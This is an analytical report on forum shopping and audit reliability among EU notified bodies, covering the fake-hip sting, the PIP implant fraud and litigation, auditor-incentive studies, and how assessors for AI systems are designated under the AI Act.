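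The reporters approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies, according to *Undercover action* (Godlee, 2012), an editorial by the *BMJ*'s editor. The journal's press release, reproduced by Medical Xpress as *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), describes bodies competing on price, speed and promised success rates. Certificate prices ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. Only a few bodies would have insisted on a clinical study, and many could not say what such a study should look like.

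Some of the replies were remarkably frank:

- An official at ITC, a Czech body, said that it was on the side of manufacturers and their products, and not of patients.
- An employee of a Turkish body called certification a "money making business".
- A Hungarian body said that its clients rarely, "if ever", failed.
- EVPU, a Slovak body, was willing to "cross the line" and give advice, which the rules on consultancy forbade.

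In Seoul, an organisation that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body gave the reporters a sales pitch that effectively guaranteed access to the European market, according to Cohen (2012) in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*. The organisation offered a "competitive" fee and claimed more than 1,000 clients. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that one body's fee depended on whether the product passed, which would give that body a financial reason to pass it.

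The reporters eventually submitted the full dossier to one body, which accepted the design and said it would approve the hip once it had seen manufacturing documents and visited the factory. It never issued a certificate, and the visit would presumably have ended the application, since the factory didn't exist. But the remaining steps concerned manufacturing, while the danger lay in the design, which the body had already accepted. A real company with a factory could well have won approval for the same hip. Newcastle University's summary also mentions provisional approval in the Czech Republic, but the *BMJ*'s editor describes only one full submission, so one is the safer count.

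Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that SGS, whose Budapest office had allegedly advised the reporters on how to market the Chinese hip as European, said its technical review would have caught the problems. The reporters never took their application that far with SGS, so its claim can't be tested. ITC said it had complied with the law, and EVPU declined to comment.

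For 13 of the 14 bodies, the investigation recorded what people said while trying to win a customer, and sales staff may promise things that reviewers later refuse. According to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a campaigning website and a weaker source, only four of the 14 raised concerns about the implant. Even if that is right, some of the other ten might have raised concerns after reading the whole file. The boasts about never rejecting anyone are also ambiguous, because a body that sends a file back until it is good enough will reject few applicants, as will a body that approves everything.

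The investigation shows that a manufacturer could, by asking around, find a body willing to accept an obviously dangerous design. It doesn't show what share of bodies would have accepted the hip, since Godlee doesn't explain how the reporters chose the 14. It also doesn't show that real manufacturers behaved like the reporters.

The *BMJ* had earlier run a more rigorous test of this kind, a randomised trial published in 1998, in which it sent peer reviewers hundreds of copies of a paper with errors inserted. Sending the Changi dossier through full assessment at all 14 bodies would have cost between €38,500 and €700,000 at the quoted prices and taken a good deal of time. Newspapers and journals can't easily afford that, but a regulator could.

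### What the official reviews found

The European Commission had already started to tighten controls in February 2012, after the French breast implant scandal. *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (European Commission, 2014) reports that by the end of 2012, nearly all the countries with notified bodies for high-risk devices had re-assessed those bodies. At least eight of these countries limited a body's activities or demanded corrections, and one body asked to give up its designation.

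By May 2014, the voluntary joint assessments had covered notified bodies in 22 of the 23 countries that had any. Every assessment found between 5 and 20 failings, and in about half the countries the assessed body had at least one major failing. Common problems included poor evidence of staff qualifications and superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical evaluations. One body lost its designation completely. Several others stopped work during 2013, either without a joint assessment or before one was announced.

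Some of those bodies may well have left because they expected to fail. Small ones could also have decided that the new requirements cost more than their device work earned.

The number of notified bodies fell from 78 in 2012 to 55 by May 2017, when the MDR entered into force, according to Citeline's *Hungary’s New Designation Pushes EU Medical Device Notified Body Count To 50*. This fall is poor evidence of how many bodies had been lenient. The withdrawals the Commission described in 2014 account for only a handful of the 23 that disappeared. Mergers and ordinary business decisions may explain many of the rest, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same countries.

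The inspections are good evidence that assessors differed in quality, which forum shopping requires. The Commission also warned that these differences could distort competition between manufacturers and between notified bodies. The inspections did not measure whether manufacturers exploited the differences. The investigation, Shuren's testimony and the Commission's warning suggest that they did, but this evidence is anecdotal.

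Following individual manufacturers would give better evidence. Researchers would need to know which assessor refused a product or found serious faults in it, and which one certified it afterwards. The total number of refused applications doesn't show where the refused manufacturers went next.

### Twenty-eight million car tests

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) provides that kind of detail for a different market, vehicle emissions testing in New York State. Cars there must pass a test at a licensed private garage. The driver chooses the garage, and the state fixes the price, which during the study was about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages earn much more from repairs than from tests, so they want drivers to return. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to use the same garage the next year.

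The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. For each garage, they counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. After controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the area, they found that each additional rival was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate.

Only about 7% of cars failed, and one extra rival garage nearby reduced those failures by about 1.3%. The researchers estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no garage had had a nearby rival.

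Nearby rivals could raise pass rates for other reasons, for example if garages in busy areas are better at repairs. The researchers therefore checked whether the effect was strongest where cheating was easiest or most rewarding:

| Group of tests | Change in pass rate per extra nearby rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000, whose tests are easier to manipulate | +0.254 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | About 0 |
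| Garages established for more than a year | +0.073 |
| Garages in their first year of testing | +0.293 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages | About 0 |

The difference between older and newer cars is the most convincing of these results. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before the test, but the car must then be driven until its self-checks have run again. The rules allowed two unfinished checks on cars built up to 2000 and only one on newer cars. Better repairs would be unlikely to produce a gap at exactly that model year. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby.

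Bennett and colleagues still caution that their results are not definitively causal, because garages choose where to open. They also cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail pass fraudulently. If those estimates are roughly right, nearby competition explains only a small part of the cheating. Letting customers choose and pay the tester may cause more of it than the number of testers does, although even a garage with no neighbour within two blocks competes with others a short drive away.

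Like these garages, notified bodies are private firms that apply a public standard to customers who want to pass and may bring years of further business. But a driver can try another garage the same afternoon, while changing notified bodies can take a manufacturer a year. The luxury car result suggests that customers who seldom leave get little leniency, so the MDR's slow procedures may unintentionally provide some protection against it.

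New York garages could not compete on price, so leniency was one of the few things they could offer. Notified bodies set their own fees, so they can also win customers by charging less. Some of them may charge less because they work efficiently, and some because they spend fewer hours on the file, which can make an assessment lenient even if no one intended it.

More competition doesn't always lead to more misconduct. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to newcomers by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. Notified bodies do specialise to some extent, and a reviewer may find it harder to ignore a dangerous hip implant than a car's excess emissions. The car study is good evidence that competition can make assessors more lenient, but its 0.089-point estimate can't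 be applied to medical devices.

### The MDR's rules against shopping

Article 53 of the MDR keeps the old ban on applying to several bodies at once. It also requires a manufacturer to tell a new body about any earlier application that another body refused or that the manufacturer withdrew before a decision. The earlier body must inform the other bodies through the EU database Eudamed. These rules make it less useful for a manufacturer to have 14 bodies to choose from, since the next reviewer knows that another body found a problem or that the manufacturer left early.

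The warning is useful only if the new body receives it and acts on it. The European Commission lists delays in making Eudamed mandatory among the difficulties of introducing the new rules, so for years bodies depended more on manufacturers' honesty. A new body that learns of a refusal may examine the file more closely, but it also stands to earn a fee.

A certified manufacturer may move to another body under Article 58. The manufacturer, the new body and, where practicable, the old one must agree on when the old certificates become invalid, who takes over which tasks, and how documents will be transferred. The agreement prevents a manufacturer from using two certificates at once or leaving a product without a responsible assessor. The manufacturer doesn't have to justify the move, so it can leave an auditor for being too strict without hiding the reason.

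None of these rules covers the stage before an application, which the reporters exploited. They asked 14 bodies for quotations and submitted a full application to one, and a manufacturer may still do that today. Bodies may also offer "structured dialogue" at this stage, which an honest small company, such as the one selling the triage assistant, needs. But a manufacturer can use the same conversations to compare how strictly each body reads the rules, without having any refusal to disclose.

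The European Commission will require itemised quotations from February 2027. These could help such a manufacturer, because a low price for the file review suggests a quick reading. The annual reports on speed and cost will make assessors even easier to compare.

After the 2012 investigation, the notified bodies offered their own remedy, a code of conduct. Their association, Team-NB, said in *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2015) that the system had met its objectives but needed better implementation, and that the code had become mandatory for members. By 2014 the association had about 30 members, which issued most EU certificates, and had set up an internal check on whether they followed the code. This may have helped with bodies that cared about their reputation, but a body that wanted to stay lenient could choose not to join.

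### Does a shortage cure leniency?

Manufacturers can seek out a lenient assessor only if they have a choice, and in the first years of the MDR many complained that they had none. An assessor with a long queue has little reason to give in to a customer who threatens to leave. It can ask for a better study and, if the manufacturer refuses, start on the next file. On this reasoning, the shortage of assessors should have made them stricter.

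It probably did weaken the commercial pressure, but it brought other problems. A body with too many files can choose the manufacturers whose work is easiest or most profitable, which disadvantages a first-time applicant with one product. Overworked reviewers may also miss faults, or avoid questions that would lead to another round of correspondence. Lawmakers repeatedly extended old certificates, which allowed thousands of products to stay on sale without a full assessment under the stricter rules, a larger concession than any single notified body could have made.

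The shortage has since eased, and some notified bodies now fear closure. They resemble New York's new garages, 40% of which closed within a year and which responded most strongly to competition. The resemblance gives regulators a reason to watch notified bodies more closely now than in 2022, but it isn't evidence that any of them has lowered its standards.

Cutting the number of bodies would probably not solve the problem unless the cut were drastic. In the New York data, the first nearby rival raised pass rates about three times as much as the average rival did, and pass rates kept rising until about the sixth. If notified bodies behaved similarly, a manufacturer choosing among 50 would have about as much leverage as one choosing among 78. That leverage depends on the number of bodies designated for the manufacturer's kind of product, which may be very small for unusual devices.

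### The same pressures in AI

Several of the conditions that went with leniency in New York are likely to recur in AI assessment. New assessors will need customers, since the bodies designated for biometric systems will have no established clients under the AI Act. Garages became more lenient with the cars whose tests left them room to cheat, and the requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy also leaves assessors a lot of room. Until a standard sets a minimum, a reviewer who accepts too few test cases for face recognition, or a weak comparison between groups of people, could defend that decision as professional judgement.

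Price competition may also be stronger in AI. If assessors work mostly on documents and software, a manufacturer can use one in another country without paying for many visits, so more assessors compete for each customer. Small companies have little money, so they will be tempted by the cheapest quotation even if they don't want to deceive anyone. A company like the triage firm might then pay for a certificate and still not learn that its test cases left out severe asthma.

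Some of the safeguards carry over to AI. AI medical devices stay under the MDR's procedures, including its rules on refusals. For other systems that need a notified body, the AI Act also requires applicants to declare that they have not applied elsewhere, and bodies must inform one another of refusals. Providers of police and immigration systems cannot shop for an assessor, because a public authority acts as the notified body. Regulators could also run the same hidden test cases on AI systems certified by different bodies and compare the results at little cost, which they cannot do with hip implants.

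Most small companies that build on AI models will never need to look for a lenient assessor, because the Act lets them assess themselves.

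## How reliable are the audits?

Even an assessor that wasn't chosen for its leniency can miss a fraud. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, audited the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) for more than twelve years and maintained its certificates until 2010. For over seven of those years, PIP filled many of its breast implants with an industrial silicone gel that was not part of the approved design. About 300,000 women in up to 65 countries had PIP implants, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

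### The gel that PIP stopped buying

The most exact account of the audits comes from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. TÜV first approved PIP's quality management system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. When breast implants moved up to class III, PIP also had to submit their design, which it did on 25 February 2004. TÜV issued the design certificate 19 days later.

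The file named one filling, a medical gel from the American supplier NuSil, but by then PIP had been using another gel for sixteen months. A closer reading of the file would not have revealed this, because the file described a product that PIP had partly stopped making.

That left the factory audits, which TÜV's French sister company took part in roughly once a year. TÜV told PIP's managers in advance when the auditors would come. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, and they deleted records of buying it from the firm's purchasing database.

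They did not touch the records of the approved gel, which showed purchases dropping sharply from 2002 and none in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV's auditors were on site from 24 to 26 November 2004 and checked the purchasing department. Some of them later told police that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

TÜV argued in court that comparing purchases with production was complicated accounting, because PIP bought many materials, made other kinds of implant, and might have held old stock or cancelled orders. It said auditors would attempt the comparison only if they already suspected something. This is a fair point about a dip in purchases, but a much weaker one about a year with no orders. If an implant holds 300 grams of gel, 20,000 implants need six tonnes, and an auditor could have asked to see the stockpile.

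The French medical devices regulator ended PIP's fraud after its inspectors visited on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found implants filled with a different gel from the one in the file. Le Quotidien du Médecin links the inspection to an abnormal rate of ruptures. TÜV told the courts that until 2007 about 0.04% of PIP's gel implants had ruptured, in line with other makers, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. If that is right, complaints gave no useful warning for most of the fraud, and an assessor relying on them would have waited seven years.

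PIP went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection. Health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because the gel was inflammatory and the implants could rupture early. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, maintained that his gel was harmless. He received a four-year sentence, partly for defrauding TÜV, and an appeal court upheld it in 2016.

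### Who pays when the assessor misses it?

After PIP went bankrupt, the women sought compensation from its assessor, TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-219/15*, 2017). The German judges asked the Court of Justice what the old device directive required of a notified body.

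Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports that notified bodies, which audit medical devices, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take the steps needed to find out. National law determined whether a body that failed to do so owed money to patients.

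Courts then applied the same rule to the same audits and reached opposite results. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that 20 regional and 17 higher regional courts in Germany dismissed the claims in more than 240 decisions. Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed the claims. TÜV is reporting its own victories, but a count of court decisions would be hard to falsify.

French courts reversed one another over a decade on whether TÜV was liable for faulty breast implants. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in November 2013. DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reports that the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in July 2015. That ruling would have forced some 1,700 women to repay their compensation, but the Cour de cassation overturned it in October 2018, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty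 breast implants* (2018).

Three appeal courts reached different conclusions about TÜV's liability in 2021. In January, the Versailles court ruled for TÜV. In February, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021), hearing a newer and larger case, held TÜV liable. It awarded 13,456 claimants €3,000 each as an advance on the final sum and rejected the claims of 6,205 others as inadmissible. In May, the Paris court held TÜV liable only from September 2006 to April 2010. According to a summary on justice.fr (2021), the advances in the Paris case were €3,000 to €6,000.

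On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation ruled on several of these cases. It upheld the finding that TÜV and its French subcontractor had failed in their duty of vigilance. It held that the missing gel orders were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the gel only when they expected auditors. Asking the supplier how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed it.

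This reasoning is somewhat circular, because an assessor need not read business records without evidence of a problem, and here the evidence was in those records. The French judges avoided this circularity because the auditors had visited the purchasing department and, by their own account, looked at supplies. Auditors who had skipped that step might have been in a stronger legal position, so the ruling could perversely encourage auditors to check less.

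The Cour de cassation overturned part of the Aix appeal court's judgment. The Aix court had held TÜV liable for implants from April 2001 onward, although the fraud started in late 2002 and the audit that should have caught it took place in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon. The start date for liability could matter a great deal to the women who received the implants, because TÜV may owe nothing for implants that PIP sold before an attentive auditor would have noticed the fraud.

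The latest rulings that Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026) describe in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* are from 31 January and 5 June 2024. In both, the Cour de cassation kept to its position that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

Some women have received more than the advance. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that 13 won an average of €16,555 each. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports an award to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them British, which averages a similar amount per person.

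TÜV still rejects the blame. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that the criminal courts treated the company as a victim of PIP and that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. The two sets of rulings are compatible, because PIP deceived TÜV and TÜV made the deception easier than it should have been.

### Surprise visits

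The scandal changed how notified bodies audit. In September 2013 the European Commission issued a *Recommendation on the audits and assessments performed by notified bodies*. Under it, they should visit every manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years, and more often if the devices are risky. Two auditors should spend at least a day there and compare the amount of critical raw material with the number of finished products. In the same month, the Commission made joint assessments of the notified bodies compulsory.

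The MDR made surprise visits mandatory but lengthened the interval between them to five years. For class III devices, it also requires auditors to check, where appropriate, that the quantities of parts and materials match the quantities of finished devices, a check that PIP's auditors missed.

PIP's substitution lasted about seven years and five months. A rule requiring a surprise visit every five years would have guaranteed one in that time, possibly as late as the fifth year, and a rule requiring one every three years would have guaranteed two. Either would have been better than what happened, although a firm that has already had its surprise visit for the cycle can relax somewhat.

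Good evidence of the effect of unannounced audits in practice is hard to find. Team-NB's count of withdrawn certificates doesn't show how many manufacturers failed an unannounced audit. A falling number of scandals would prove little, since frauds like PIP's are rare in any year. A better test would compare the faults auditors find on announced and unannounced visits to the same kind of factory. Notified bodies must hold the records for this, and a regulator could ask for them.

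The triage company could deceive its auditors much as PIP did, by getting its assistant certified with an expensive language model and then quietly switching to a cheaper one. A check like the one on PIP's purchases would catch this. The model's maker bills by usage, so an auditor could compare the invoices with the number of conversations patients had. The MDR's rule on quantities covers only class III devices, and the triage assistant is probably in class IIb, so auditors would have to think of this check on their own.

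### Safety alerts in Europe and America

PIP was a single, unusually dishonest firm. A broader test of European assessors compares how devices performed after approval in Europe, where private bodies decide, and in the United States, where the FDA decides.

In *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received European approval between 2005 and 2010, and recorded which ones later had a safety alert or recall.

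| | Devices | With a safety alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| Approved first in the EU | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| Approved first in the US | 77 | 11 (14%) |

After statistical adjustment, the devices that reached Europe first had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 6.2, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

One objection is that devices approved earlier have had longer to go wrong. The adjusted figure accounts for most of this because it compares rates over time, not just totals. It can't fully account for surgeons' experience. A device that reaches America two years after Europe benefits from what European surgeons have learned in the meantime, an advantage that a device launched first in America lacks in its early years.

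A harder objection is that the two groups contain different products. Only 206 of the 309 devices won approval in both places, and 129 of those came to Europe first. The other 103 in the European group had no American approval. Some of their makers may have expected the FDA to refuse them, and others may not have wanted to sell in America. Firms may also launch their most novel devices in Europe because approval is quicker there, and novel devices tend to have more problems whoever approves them.

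The two systems also had different standards. For high-risk devices, the FDA required evidence of effectiveness, while European law at the time required that a device be safe and perform as its maker intended. Even a perfectly strict notified body would therefore have certified some devices that the FDA would have rejected. The study is decent evidence that patients in Europe took on more risk with new devices, but much weaker evidence that assessors were careless.

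*EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment* (2011), a Boston Consulting Group study commissioned by Eucomed, a forerunner of the trade association MedTech Europe, found no meaningful difference between Europe and America in serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. But manufacturers sell many of the same products in both markets, and a fault in a shared product leads to recalls in both, wherever the maker first got approval. Comparing market totals would therefore hide most of the difference that Hwang and colleagues were looking for.

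Both comparisons predate the MDR, which demands more clinical evidence. Nobody should apply the 2.9 to devices that notified bodies certify today.

### When does honesty pay?

An auditor who finds a problem can report it and perhaps lose the client, or overlook it and hope. Call the profit from keeping the client by being lenient π. Call the chance that someone later discovers the false pass and traces it to the auditor p, and the loss if that happens L. The loss includes damages, lost designation and other clients who leave. Honest reporting pays when

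p × L > π

The following numbers are invented. A client brings in €20,000 of profit a year for five years and would certainly leave after an honest report, so π is €100,000. Lying carries a 1% chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor €4 million, so the expected loss is €40,000. That is less than π, so lying is more profitable. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Invented case | p | L | p × L | π | Does honesty pay? |
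|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | €4 million | €40,000 | €100,000 | No |
| Regulator rechecks some audits | 5% | €4 million | €200,000 | €100,000 | Yes |
| Courts award three times as much | 1% | €12 million | €120,000 | €100,000 | Barely |
| Only one client in four would leave | 1% | €4 million | €40,000 | €25,000 | Yes |
| A third party assigns and pays the auditor | 1% | €4 million | €40,000 | About 0 | Yes |

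The last row is the most robust. When the client has no say over who audits it, honesty pays even if exposure is unlikely.

Delay weakens the threat of damages. The audit that should have caught PIP took place in November 2004, and no appeal court held TÜV liable until February 2021. At 5% interest, a €4 million loss sixteen years from now is worth about €1.8 million today. A small assessor also can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance helps the victims, but it moves much of the loss to the insurer, and the auditor bears that part only if its premium depends on how well it audits. Losing a designation is a better deterrent in these respects, because it happens sooner and insurance can't restore the designation.

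The inequality applies to an auditor who knows about the problem, and no French court found that TÜV did. The calculation is slightly different for a careless auditor. Suppose, again with invented odds, that one client in a thousand is a fraud like PIP, that comparing purchases with production would catch it 80% of the time, and that half of all such frauds eventually come out. The advances that the Aix court ordered in 2021 came to about €40 million (13,456 × €3,000). The comparison would then save the auditor 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.5 × €40 million, or about €16,000, in expected liability per client, and it would take perhaps half a day.

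On these numbers, a sensible firm would have compared the quantities. So the PIP failure may have come less from a calculated wish to keep a client than from inattention to something that almost never happens. A rule requiring the comparison does more to correct that inattention than a larger fine, which does little.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, as manufacturers do in European device certification.

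Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for some of the factories. They randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. For two years, 2009 and 2010, 240 plants carried on as before. The other 233 had a new system with several parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
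- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could neither bargain nor withhold payment.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the same measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how close their readings were to the back-checks.

Audits under the old system were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while measurements taken for the study found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, and there is no reason to expect actual emissions to do that.

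Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. They had the same people, equipment and skills in both groups, so they already knew how to measure smoke under the old rules.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The regulator could shut plants down, and once the reports were accurate, the plants with the highest readings had reason to fear closure.

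The experiment tested random assignment, payment from a central pool and back-checks as a package, so it can't separate their effects. The inequality suggests that they reinforce one another, since random assignment and pooled payment shrink π while back-checks raise p. A regulator that copied only one of them shouldn't expect the whole effect.

Europe's assessors also differ from Gujarat's auditors. They are formally supervised, their staff have long careers and reputations to protect, and there is no evidence that half their reports are false. Smoke is easier to recheck than a conformity assessment, because a second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Under the MDR, national authorities review a sample of each notified body's assessments, but they mostly reread the same documents and don't repeat the measurements.

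*Monitoring global supply chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories around the world that supply big brands. Consistent with the Gujarat findings, auditors recorded more violations when the buyer paid for the audit than when the factory did. They also recorded more when the individual auditor had not been to that factory before, when the audit team had more experience and training, and when the team included at least one woman.

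Those audits were not randomly assigned, so factories that pay for their own may differ in other ways. They may be proud of their conditions, for example, and have fewer violations to record. This explains the finding on repeat visits less well, since an auditor who knows a factory should, if anything, find more violations there. The MDR already limits how long one lead auditor may visit the same manufacturer, and this result supports that rule.

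### What EU law uses and leaves out

The European rules mostly raise p and L. They do very little about π.

| Lever | Medical devices, under the MDR | The AI Act's own notified-body procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Compulsory insurance; national law decides whether patients can claim | The same |
| Supervision | National monitoring, plus joint assessments with experts from other countries | National monitoring; the Commission and other countries may object to a designation |
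| Surprise visits | At least once every five years | Periodic audits, with no duty to come unannounced |
| Assignment by a third party | No | Only for police, migration and EU bodies, and for a few systems under the AI Office |
| Pooled payment | No | No |

Of these, liability varies the most between countries. A certificate is valid in every member state, but a woman with a PIP breast implant could win damages from the assessor in a Toulon court and not in a Frankfurt one. An assessor weighing its risks will consider its average liability across countries, which is lower than the French awards suggest.

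The AI Act's procedure for biometric systems doesn't provide for surprise visits, though the notified body may run extra tests during its periodic audits. Market surveillance authorities can arrive unannounced, but they cover every product on the market. For medical devices, TÜV-Verband says the pending MDR reform would largely abolish surprise visits. The reform is meant to save manufacturers money, and surprise visits are easy to cut because the benefit of preventing fraud doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

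The route through the AI Office is the closest to the Gujarat arrangement because the provider cannot choose its assessor. But the provider still pays the notified body directly, whereas auditors in Gujarat were paid a fixed price from a pool. This difference may not matter much if the provider cannot withhold the fee or switch assessors next time.

Extending assignment to all notified bodies would have drawbacks. Manufacturers could no longer choose the body that knows their kind of device best. An authority would have to choose from those with the right specialists, and for unusual devices there may be only one or two. An assigned assessor with a guaranteed fee also has less reason to be quick or helpful, and long waits already hurt small firms. Gujarat used back-checks to deal with idle auditors, and without something similar, assignment might make assessors less lenient but slower.

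## Will enough AI assessors be ready by 2027 and 2028?

Europe has 53 notified bodies for medical devices and diagnostics, but their designations under the device laws do not count under the AI Act. A national authority has to decide separately that a body has the staff and independence to assess AI.

### How many are there now?

The Commission must publish and keep up to date a list of the bodies designated under the Act and the activities each may carry out, according to the legal text on its *Article 35* page. Only that list can confirm how many bodies have been designated. A total that is undated or doesn't come from the list is best ignored, since AI Act bodies are easily confused with the 53 that assess devices.

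Indirect evidence suggests that very few assessors have been designated. After negotiators agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026, Team-NB wrote that designation procedures could start only once the EU and national governments had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. Bodies that assess only biometric systems might have been quicker, so a few could already be designated.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities and their notifying authorities, which designate the assessors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that only nine of the 27 had named both by 17 June 2026.

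| Position on 17 June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority named | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One named, or a bill or announcement pending | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither named | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

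A government can name an authority by law or decree, but the authority can't do its job without staff who can tell a good AI assessor from a bad one. The institute's count doesn't measure whether authorities have such staff.

The gaps matter most in the countries where assessors are based. A company can hire an assessor from any member state, so a Greek start-up doesn't have to wait for Greece. But an assessor must apply in the country where it is established, and many of the big certifiers are in countries that were late. The TÜV companies are German, and the British group BSI runs its EU notified body from the Netherlands, where the government didn't publish a draft law until April 2026.

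Since June, Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, has cleared the law that implements the AI Act, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, explains on its page *Notification* that authorities already responsible for assessors under product laws will do the same under the AI Act, unless lawmakers decide otherwise. A German device assessor would then probably deal with an authority that already knows it.

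### One application instead of two

Team-NB had asked for something like this. RAPS reported in October 2025 that the association wanted officials to use the existing frameworks for appointing notified bodies, because its members were already certifying AI products under official supervision.

The July 2026 amendments went some way towards that. A body can submit a single application and go through one assessment for both the AI Act and a product law. A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and the designation then counts for all of them. The body can reuse documents and certificates from its earlier designations. The authority that handles the body under the product law also handles the combined application, unless the member state chooses another one. This should help in countries that haven't named an AI authority.

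But the combined procedure exists only where the product law also provides for it. The MDR's original text, adopted seven years before the AI Act, has no such procedure. Lawmakers could add one through the pending reform. Until they do, a device assessor can reuse its paperwork but still has to go through a separate designation.

The saving will also be smaller for some kinds of assessor. Jacobs and colleagues mapped the procedures and found that many product laws let a notified body examine a specimen of a product without auditing the company. Under the amended Article 43, the assessor must also review the provider's quality management system and keep it under surveillance, so a laboratory that has only examined toys would need auditors as well as AI specialists.

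### What does a code prove?

A designation covers only certain kinds of AI system. The new Annex XIV lists 22 codes of three types:

- Eleven AIP codes stand for the product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices.
- Three AIB codes cover biometrics, with one each for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition.
- Eight AIH codes describe the technology, from expert systems to machine learning on text, images or sound.

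An assessor's scope combines these codes. For the triage assistant, a designated body would need the medical device code and AIH 0301, which covers "generative AI systems, including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models". AIH 0401 covers systems based on other emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Agentic systems act on their own, for example by booking appointments.

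The boundary between these two codes is unclear. Suppose the triage company lets its assistant book the appointments it recommends. The assistant is now an agent, but it is still a generative system built on a general-purpose model, so AIH 0301 already covers it. Read literally, AIH 0401 would then apply only to agents that don't use generative AI, which are a small minority. Lawmakers presumably meant assessors of language-model agents to hold both codes, and a cautious company would look for an assessor with both.

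AIH 0301 is also very broad, covering a triage assistant, a voice generator in a toy and a tool that drafts radiology reports. It doesn't distinguish between a company that trained its own model and one that uses someone else's, although an assessor would need to ask each company quite different questions.

According to a recital in the amending regulation, the codes should ensure that assessors are "fully competent" for the systems they assess. But a code proves only that an authority accepted a body's application for that kind of system, after looking at staff records, procedures and perhaps an accreditation certificate. Jacobs and colleagues note that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers the standard EN ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act's own procedure. This is a general standard from 2012 for organisations that certify products, processes and services. Accreditation to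 it can show that a certifier is impartial and well organised, but the standard contains nothing specific on how to test a language model.

The code would be stronger evidence if the authority granted it only after the candidate had reviewed a real generative system with known faults. Annex XIV does not require this. The Commission can add, remove or move codes as the technology changes, so it could at least split AIH 0301 into narrower codes.

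### An interim power with an unclear end

Under Article 43(3), a body already notified under a product law may check AI systems in products covered by that law against the AI Act's requirements, without waiting for a further designation. It doesn't need an AIH code either, so the triage company can't use the codes to choose an assessor during this period.

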